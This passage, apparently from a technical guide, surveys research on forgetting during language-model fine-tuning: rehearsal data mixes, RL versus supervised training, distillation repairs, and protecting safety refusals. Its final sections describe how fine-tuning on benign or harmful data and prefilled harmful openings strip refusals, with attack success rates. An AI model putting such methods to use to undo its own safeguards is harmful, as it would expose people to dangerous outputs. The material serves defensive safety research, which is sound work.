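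Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed when scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, collapsed. The Verilog experiment used only knowledge tests, so the near-complete protection it found may not have extended to instruction following. Training on answers written by other authors lowered MMLU scores the most, by 18 points in one model. Substitute text did similar harm in the Verilog experiment, since it also taught the model someone else's way of writing.

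The recipe takes little extra work for a developer with a chat model. Shi and colleagues had each model answer 9,600 general instructions once, covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, and the same answers can be reused in any later fine-tune of that model. They gave the rehearsal loss a weight of 0.25. With a weight of 4, one model lost a quarter of its gain on the new facts. Their tests cover much the same abilities as the rehearsal prompts, so the results don't show what happens to abilities the prompts leave out, such as refusals. A later section covers how to rehearse refusals.

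Even for general text, 1% old data may be too little in longer runs on larger models. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal documents. Although 10% of the training mix came from the model's original pretraining data, its loss on general text rose by 0.125 and its scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 6.7 points. They then selected the examples for each batch by scoring old and new ones together. An old example scores highly if the model's loss on it has risen since the start of training, and a new one if a model already specialised in the domain predicts it much better than the model being trained. At the same legal performance, this method reduced the rise in loss to 0.071 and the fall in test scores to 4.9 points. Across their models and domains, the share of old data it selected began near zero and reached 19%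 to 32% by the end.

Thede and colleagues also used Nemotron's data in place of the Qwen models' unreleased data, with the ordinary next-token loss. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on German, making Nemotron's data 32% of the training data reduced the drop on the multiple-choice tests from 10.8 points to 3.9, and German performance was almost the same as without it.

The timing of rehearsal seems to matter less than its content. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) scheduled rehearsal by estimating how quickly a model would forget each example. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this scored an average of only 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than rehearsal at fixed intervals.

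### A working mixture

Jupiter-N is a 120-billion-parameter chat model that the British company Locai Labs adapted from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The company wanted to add Welsh and knowledge of British culture, and to make the model better at operating a computer through typed commands. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) lists everything that went into the model.

| Training data | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
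|---|---|---|
| Command-line sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| Welsh chat, parliamentary debates and laws | 57,500 | 45.7 |
| British culture and the model's own identity | 3,400 | 1.6 |
| Rehearsal: Nemotron's original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Rehearsal: Nemotron's new answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Rehearsal: Nemotron's reasoning on other problems | 2,100 | 3.3 |

The three rehearsal sets make up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens. A percentage copied from another project can therefore be off by a factor of two or more if it's unclear whether it refers to examples or tokens.

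Training used one pass of rank-16 LoRA at a low learning rate. The IFEval score rose from 79.9% to 81.0% with reasoning off and stayed at 90.2% with it on. Scores on a harder instruction-following test rose by about 4 points in both modes, and the school mathematics score stayed at 94%. The score on a Welsh version of MMLU rose from 56% to 61%.

Drayson credits the rehearsal data, but there was no run at this size without it, and the gentle settings alone may have been enough to protect the model. The instruction-following data may have taught the model new skills as well as preserving old ones.

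Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron were less successful. With reasoning off, IFEval fell from 83.7% to 80.0% despite rehearsal of the model's own answers, and to 76.9% when the mixture also included Welsh chat. Drayson responded by adding Nemotron's original instruction-following data to the final mixture. Other settings changed between the trials, so we can't tell from them which ingredient mattered, but they did reveal the problem before Locai Labs paid for the large run.

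## Training on the model's own outputs, and repairing damage afterwards

In rehearsal, a model trains on its own text to keep its old abilities and on other data to learn the new task. A model can also learn the new task from its own attempts, and it then tends to forget less because training mainly shifts probability between answers it could already give. If ordinary fine-tuning has already damaged the old abilities, the original model can help restore them by grading the damaged model's answers token by token.

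### Imitating examples and reinforcing attempts

Supervised fine-tuning imitates fixed answers, which usually come from people or from another model. For a question x and an example answer y, it minimises the usual loss

−log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes y itself, a program or a person scores it, and training minimises

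−A(x, y) log π(y|x)

Data is on-policy when it comes from the current version of the model being trained. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage A by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A is positive for answers that scored above the group's average and negative for those that scored below it.

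Suppose a model gives a short correct answer to a question 30% of the time, a long correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. If every training example is a long correct answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes the share of long correct answers towards 100%. At 100%, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. A reward for correctness doesn't favour either length. If we discard the wrong answers and keep the rest in their original proportions, we get 75% short and 25% long answers, and the divergence is log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that always answers correctly.

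### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. It also claims that this divergence, measured on the new task's inputs, predicts how much the model forgets.

Their theorem covers a reward that is either 0 or 1. It treats RL as a repetition of two moves:

q_t = the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(q‖π_t)

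π_{t+1} = the available model with the smallest KL(q_t‖π)

The first step applies the filtering from the example above to the current model π_t, and the second fits the model to the filtered answers. Under certain conditions, repeating these steps converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the original model. One condition is that the available models form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, which neural networks generally don't. The theorem therefore helps explain why a real language model would tend to stay close to the original, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

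Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can in simulation. They used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each of the two methods achieved between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. They measured forgetting with six general tests, including IFEval and MMLU, for the language model, and with opening and closing drawers for the robot model.

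In all four settings, RL improved performance on the new task with little or no loss of old abilities, while supervised fine-tuning caused greater losses as performance on the new task improved. The contrast was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities. The models' representations of Wikipedia paragraphs also changed less under RL. On a similarity measure where 1 means no change in how the paragraphs relate to one another, the models trained with RL scored 0.94 and those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task.

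The researchers needed far more runs to find out what predicts forgetting than were practical with large models, so they used a small network. They pretrained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different outputs solved the task. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting on the clothing images each measure explained (R², with a quadratic fit).

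| Measure of drift | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖fine-tuned), new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖original), new task | 0.93 |
| Distance between weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Squared distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of drift, they trained a network with supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise drift. For each image, they sampled a label from the digits of the correct parity, in proportion to the probabilities the original network gave those digits. Of all the correct solutions, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original network, and supervised fine-tuning on it caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. RL's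 advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give, and RL is one way to find suitable answers.

The KL measure needs no old data, but it doesn't fully account for forgetting. In the language models, it predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The two-weight model from the first section reached the same new output whether or not training included the old example, so drift on the new task was identical, but only including the old example prevented forgetting. The measure is most useful for comparing runs that train on the new task alone.

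### Does the data have to be fresh?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on larger models. They confirmed that RL causes less forgetting, but found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on the other tests, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and the answers for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

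| Gain / fall (points) | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught instruction following better than RL did, so RL caused less forgetting there partly because it taught the model less. On Countdown, RL taught the model far more than supervised fine-tuning did and caused no forgetting. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting in supervised runs, but those runs did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

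The result mostly doesn't depend on GRPO's usual KL penalty, since removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't normalise scores within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) likewise found that training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, so punishing wrong answers isn't essential either.

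How much the model forgot depended on how recently it had written its training data. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes, the model still forgot much more than with RL. A few answers per question are a poor sample of everything the model might write, and repeated training can make it memorise them, so it can forget even though the answers come from the filtered distribution closest to the original model. When the researchers had the model write new answers before each pass, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat the earlier supervised scores with little or no forgetting. A developer with an automatic checker can therefore get much of RL's benefit from ordinary fine-tuning software by alternating between sampling, filtering and training.

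Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target‖model), which is large when the model gives any example too little probability, so the model spreads out to cover every example. RL minimises KL(model‖target), which lets the model change one part of its behaviour and leave the rest alone. In their simulation with bell curves, when the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, supervised training lost 12% of its overlap with the old target in covering 90% of the new one, while RL lost almost none. When a single curve represented both, RL lost slightly more than supervised training (70% against 64%).

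### Repairing a company assistant

RL is a poor way to teach new facts, because a model can't be rewarded for a fact it never guesses. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) set out to train an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It taught the facts by ordinary fine-tuning and then repaired the damage to instruction following.

The starting point was Qwen3-8B, a chat model. Some runs mixed the documents with general chat requests from Tulu 3, an open collection, paired with Qwen3-8B's own answers.

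| Version | Company questions (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Thinking Machines tried mixing company documents and chat data in many proportions. Using at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's instruction following, but no proportion kept the original IFEval score. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost instruction following.

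The repair uses on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that a student model has written. Here the student is the damaged model and the teacher is the original Qwen3-8B.

1. Take a batch of 64 Tulu 3 requests, which have nothing to do with the company documents.
2. Have the student write four answers to each.
3. Run the teacher over each answer to get the probability it would have given to every token, given the text before it. The teacher writes nothing, so this takes one pass per answer.
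4. Give each token the advantage log π_teacher − log π_student, then make an ordinary RL update.

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the advantage is −2.3 and the update makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the advantage is +0.4. The average advantage over the student's own text is −KL(student‖teacher), so training moves the student back towards the original model's behaviour on these requests.

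More supervised training on the original model's answers can make the model worse. In an extreme case, Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. In theory it had nothing to learn, but its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Sampling noise in each batch makes the model drift, so the old samples gradually stop matching what it would now write. Distillation avoids this because, like the KL penalty in the previous section, it makes no update while the student and teacher match and pulls the student back if it drifts.

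The repaired assistant had almost the same company knowledge as the version trained only on documents, and its IFEval score was 38 points higher. That score was still 2 points below the original model's, but this gap is well within the test's noise. Even the 4-point gain from the repair, from 79% to 83%, is close to the noise level. Company knowledge also rose by 5 points during the repair, although the repair data contained no company facts. Perhaps the model became better at using facts it had already learned.

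As with a KL penalty, the choice of inputs matters. The original Qwen3-8B can answer only 18% of the company questions, so using it as a teacher on those questions would probably undo the new learning.

### Using the same model as a better-informed teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) prevent most of the damage with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The method is for developers who have example answers but no automatic way to score new ones.

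The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives an example answer and a request to respond in its own words. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without copying every fluctuation in the student.

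This works if the teacher is both accurate and close to the original model. On tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when acting as the teacher, with an example in its prompt. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples by supervised fine-tuning, so the teacher keeps more of the original model's usual way of writing.

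The comparison also included Thinking Machines' repair, applied after supervised fine-tuning. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then IFEval.

| Method (%) | Chemistry questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 74.3 | 42.9 / 74.3 | 30.1 / 74.3 |
| Supervised | 66.2 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 49.8 | 35.5 / 56.6 |
| Supervised, then repair | 66.0 / 52.9 | 63.1 / 59.1 | 35.6 / 67.6 |
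| SDFT | 70.2 / 66.8 | 70.6 / 71.9 | 40.2 / 72.3 |

The repair left new-task scores almost unchanged but recovered only 38% to 62% of the lost IFEval points. The company assistant recovered almost completely, but it had lost only 6 points before its repair, so badly damaged models may not recover as fully. Models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot less on all three tasks, although training on chemistry still lowered IFEval by 7.5 points.

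SDFT can also teach new facts, because they can be included in the teacher's prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. On questions that depended on the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

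The method takes about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text…", even though the student is given no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer mostly prevents this.

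### When self-distillation forgets more than RL

Self-distillation gives the model feedback on every token, while GRPO gives one score per answer. More detailed feedback speeds up learning, but it can also teach habits unrelated to correctness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Denser ≠ Better* using SDPO, a similar method whose teacher receives a correct solution or other feedback. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another.

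| Method (%) | Average of ten tests after mathematics | Average after all four tasks | Tool use after all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.6 | 61.6 | 48.9 |
| GRPO | 64.5 | 69.9 | 57.7 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 64.3 | 52.6 | 9.9 |
| SDPO, teacher moving 5% towards the student per step | 60.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After one task, SDPO with a frozen teacher looked as good as GRPO on average and much better at competition mathematics (56% against 45%). The damage built up as training moved from task to task. With the fast-moving teacher, the model eventually repeated a formatting command endlessly, one that earlier tasks had required around final answers. The student overused the command, the teacher copied the student's weights, and training the student to match that teacher reinforced the overuse.

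Wang and colleagues prove that SDPO's target can't be closer to the original model than the nearest model with the same success rate, and is usually further away. In the example above with short and long answers, if the teacher always answers at length because it has read a long solution, the student learns to do so too, even though its training data is on-policy. Its divergence from the original model is then 2.30 instead of 0.92, and the extra 1.39 doesn't make its answers more correct.

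The experiment is less conclusive than the proof because SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. Wang and colleagues took both rates from SDPO's original paper, but a lower rate might have prevented some of SDPO's forgetting. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), reported slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO on a single coding task with an 8-billion-parameter model. SDPO scored 48.8% on the task and GRPO 41.2%, while IFEval fell from 83.9% to 83.2% with SDPO and to 82.2% with GRPO. These IFEval differences are too small to rank the methods, but they show that SDPO doesn't always cause serious forgetting.

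The length of training explains only part of the disagreement, since a model trained with SDFT also learned three tasks in sequence and kept its earlier skills. The studies used different models, teachers and learning rates, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences. Until one does, a developer who plans several rounds of self-distillation should test the old abilities after each round.

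Two changes made SDPO less damaging in Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs. Updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between raised the average score on five tests to 71.8%, from 65.3% with a similar amount of continuous updating. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally raised a logic score from 74.5% to 76.4% but lowered the competition mathematics score from 56.4% to 51.7%.

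### What these methods require

RL can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes gives. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight answers at a time, only about 0.8% of groups will contain a success. In every other group all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Larger groups help unless the chance of success is zero. Sampling answers and training only on the correct ones has the same limitation.

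Distillation can get past this limit if the teacher has information the student lacks. Adding an example answer, a document or an error message to the teacher's prompt may be enough. But a small model may be unable to use that information, and even a larger one may be unable to change its behaviour radically. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. The original model is a suitable teacher for restoring abilities lost in fine-tuning, but not for adding skills it never had.

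When the model never succeeds at the task and no teacher is available, the developer has to start with supervised fine-tuning. The developer can switch to RL once the model succeeds occasionally. Switching at that point, instead of waiting for the score from supervised fine-tuning to peak, should leave less damage to repair.

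## Keeping refusals intact when a model is customised

Fine-tuning can make a chat model less likely to refuse dangerous requests even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained each model for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly weakened refusals slightly less.

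After fine-tuning, the models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with most other harmful requests. In further tests on Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Mixing 250 such examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

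### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. Chat models seem to have learned this shortcut, since their predictions on harmful answers differ from the pretrained models' mainly in the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

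Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a shallow change. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and it changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

The same paper proposes a loss that protects those tokens. It multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π₀(y_t) − log π(y_t)])

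where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π₀ is the original model and π the current one. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the token more likely than it originally was. If training has raised a token's probability tenfold, the weight is 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model soon stops changing how it opens an answer but keeps learning what follows.

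| Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on | ASR, usual loss (%) | ASR, protected (%) | Task score, usual loss | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method would probably suit classification tasks less well, because the whole answer may fit within the five protected tokens. It was hardly necessary for a Gemma chat model, whose ASR stayed below 3% on all three tasks with the usual loss.

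Another remedy is to extend the original safety training to later parts of the answer. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal could follow up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's safety less. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged training on pairs of good and bad answers, which suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on such pairs.

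### What newer models lose

Fine-tuning can still make newer chat models refuse fewer harmful requests, but how many fewer depends heavily on the data. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer.

| ASR after training on (%) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
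|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chat model) | 11.3 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 random Alpaca examples | 25.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 random Dolly examples | 55.3 | 54.0 | 50.5 |
| Program code | 28.0 | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| Medical questions | 29.3 | 11.0 | 25.8 |

Studies disagree even when they use the same model and dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful replies rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. The choice of test may explain part of the gap. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on Alpaca, a judge that counted any compliance gave higher rates than one that looked for harmful content, because a model can respond safely to a dangerous request without refusing it. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the two judges often disagreed about whether the model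 was becoming safer or less safe.

Some harmless-looking training examples weaken refusals more than others. To find them, Li and colleagues first looked for the layer with the most influence on refusals. They scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused. They then ranked the examples by whether their activations at that layer looked more like those of harmful answers or those of refusals. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 worst-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 49.5%, compared with 22.5% for random ones. *DataShield* (2026) describes other filters that rank examples by their loss or gradients.

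But removing the worst examples helped much less than those figures suggest. When Li and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and task, the attack success rate was 0 to 6 points lower after removing the worst examples than after removing random ones. Filtering the data is therefore at best a supplement to other protections.

### A direct comparison of protections

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly testing how well penalties, rehearsal, gradient projection and merging preserve refusals. They safety-trained the plain pretrained Llama 2 7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then trained it for three passes on GSM8K, film-review sentiment or Python code. Every run used LoRA at rank 8. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful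 requests, with Llama Guard as the judge.

Three of the methods keep some of the safety data, equal to 5% of the task data (250 or 500 examples). Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests and refusals together with z, the scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next token. During customisation it adds

λ ‖f(x) − z‖²

to the loss, where f(x) is the current model's scores. This is an output penalty on old inputs, slightly stricter than a KL penalty because it also resists adding the same constant to every score, which wouldn't change the probabilities.

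A-GEM uses the same projection as AEGIS to remove the part of each task step that would raise the loss on the stored examples. Refresh learning rehearses the refusals in the ordinary way but takes a small unlearning step before each update, which is meant to prevent memorisation.

The other methods use no stored safety data during customisation. The hidden-state penalty, a version of LwF, keeps the last layer's activations on the customer's data close to those of the safety-trained model. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety. MagMax merges models after training. It measures how far each weight has moved from its pretrained value, first after safety training and again after customisation, and keeps the larger change. If a weight is 0.3 above its pretrained value after safety training but only 0.1 above it after customisation, MagMax keeps the 0.3 increase. It then scales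 all the chosen changes by a common factor.

| ASR / task score (%) | GSM8K | Film reviews | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Hidden-state penalty | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
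| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

LoRA alone didn't protect refusals, since the model answered two thirds of harmful requests after training on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. All three methods with access to safety data kept the attack success rate below 2%, so having the data seems to matter more than how a method uses it. EWC was too weak to protect refusals on GSM8K, and it also lowered the code score by 12 points.

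The smaller differences in task scores mean little. The GSM8K test used 500 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.9 points, so DER's 2.8-point loss could be due to chance.

The 66% is probably not a good forecast for a commercial chat model. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B had an ASR of only 3.3% after GSM8K training in the 2024 tests by Qi and colleagues. The prompts and judges differed, and safety training on 10,000 examples is also probably easier to undo than Meta's much longer process. DER also rehearsed examples from the dataset that had taught the model to refuse, which a developer customising someone else's model usually doesn't have.

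### When the customer's data contain harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues repeated the test with harmful requests and answers making up 10% of the customer's data. Without protection, the ASR rose to between 77% and 87%. DER kept it below 6% on all three tasks. Lisa (lazy safety alignment), an earlier defence that also trains on safety data during fine-tuning, kept it below 7%. Mixing in refusals with the ordinary loss did almost as well, at 6% to 7%. A-GEM was weaker, at 7% to 17%, probably because the customer's data directly contradicted the stored refusals.

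The hidden-state penalty appeared to do best on film reviews and close to best elsewhere, but its results call for caution. Its ASR was 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% on the three tasks, the same as with clean data, and two of the three task scores were also identical. Separate training runs on different data would rarely agree so closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. On GSM8K with 20% harmful data, the penalty's ASR rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5% and Lisa's 3.9%. Unlike those two methods, the penalty does not train the model on examples of refusals.

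The methods that rehearsed refusals also made the models refuse more harmless requests. After training with 10% harmful data, models trained with DER refused an average of 9% to 16% of harmless prompts across three over-refusal tests, depending on the task, and those trained with Lisa refused 9% to 24%. The unprotected models refused about 1%, but they also answered most harmful requests. Models trained with the hidden-state penalty refused 1% to 3%, but these rates come from the same runs as the method's suspicious ASR figures. Alssum and colleagues don't give a rate for the model before customisation, so it's unclear how much of the over-refusal was new. DER stored only harmful requests, and also rehearsing helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble them might reduce the problem.

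DER needed few stored refusals. With 50 instead of 250, its ASR on GSM8K with 10% harmful data rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. It also worked on other models trained on GSM8K, lowering the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma 2B. Lisa was less consistent. It left Mistral's ASR at 19.5%, and although it reduced Gemma's to 0.6%, it also lowered Gemma's mathematics test score by 9 points.

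### Correcting a LoRA update after training

SafeLoRA needs no safety data at all. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between the weights of a chat model and its plain pretrained version:

V = W_chat − W_pretrained

They treat V as the direction of safety training. After ordinary LoRA training, they compare each layer's update ΔW with a filtered copy, CΔW, where

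C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. In terms of the singular values from the section on LoRA, C multiplies each output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, so it nearly removes the parts of the update that lie in directions the chat training barely touched. If the cosine similarity between the update and its filtered copy falls below a threshold, SafeLoRA uses the copy for that layer. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

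Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 100 harmful examples scored 1.06 for harmfulness after the correction, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (worst). Replacing about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama 2, but Llama 3 needed up to 35%, so the threshold has to be set for each model.

Other groups had mixed results with SafeLoRA. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues measured attack success rates of 24.4% on GSM8K, 35.5% on code and 72.4% on film reviews. On harmless data, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint beat ordinary LoRA on both accuracy and safety for Qwen 4B on GSM8K. For Llama 8B on science problems, it was worse on both, with 69.9% accuracy against 74.1% and 6.7% harmful replies against 3.6%. V contains everything that turned the pretrained model into a chat model, including its style and helpfulness, which may be why filtering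 by V does not reliably isolate safety.

### Which safety examples to add

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples help most when only a few can be included. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 from a safety dataset. That dataset contains refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. When they added 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

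Their best method overall uses only these refusals, drawn equally from each category of harm. The table compares it with random selection from the whole safety dataset. Both are tested on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful prompts, some of them disguised.

| Safety examples added | Share of task data (%) | ASR, random choice (%) | ASR, refusals balanced by category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
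| 100 | 0.5 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 1.25 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Careful selection helps most at 100 to 150 examples, but the number of examples matters more than how they are chosen. A random set of 250 did better than the best-chosen set of 150. Beyond 500 examples, the attack success rate hardly fell, while over-refusal kept rising. The main runs used the plain pretrained Llama 2, so they show how few examples are needed to teach refusals, not how few are needed to preserve them. With chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, balanced refusals also did better than random examples at both sizes Pham and colleagues tried, 50 and 100.

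The wording of the refusals may matter too. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that a model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn an arbitrary fixed sentence, quickly and with little connection to the request. On one batch of harmful prompts, training on a fixed refusal produced a gradient eight times as large as training on answers that explained what was wrong with each request.

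To see which refusals last, researchers gave three pretrained models safety training with different kinds of answers, then trained them on 10,000 harmless instructions with no safety data. Each cell in the table shows the share of replies that were harmful before and after that second stage.

| Harmful replies, before / after (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 / 74.8 | 23.9 / 86.5 | 41.9 / 79.8 |
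| A chat model's usual answers | 46.5 / 63.8 | 18.3 / 73.2 | 37.7 / 68.7 |
| Explanations specific to the request | 28.8 / 58.7 | 10.5 / 70.1 | 35.1 / 60.6 |

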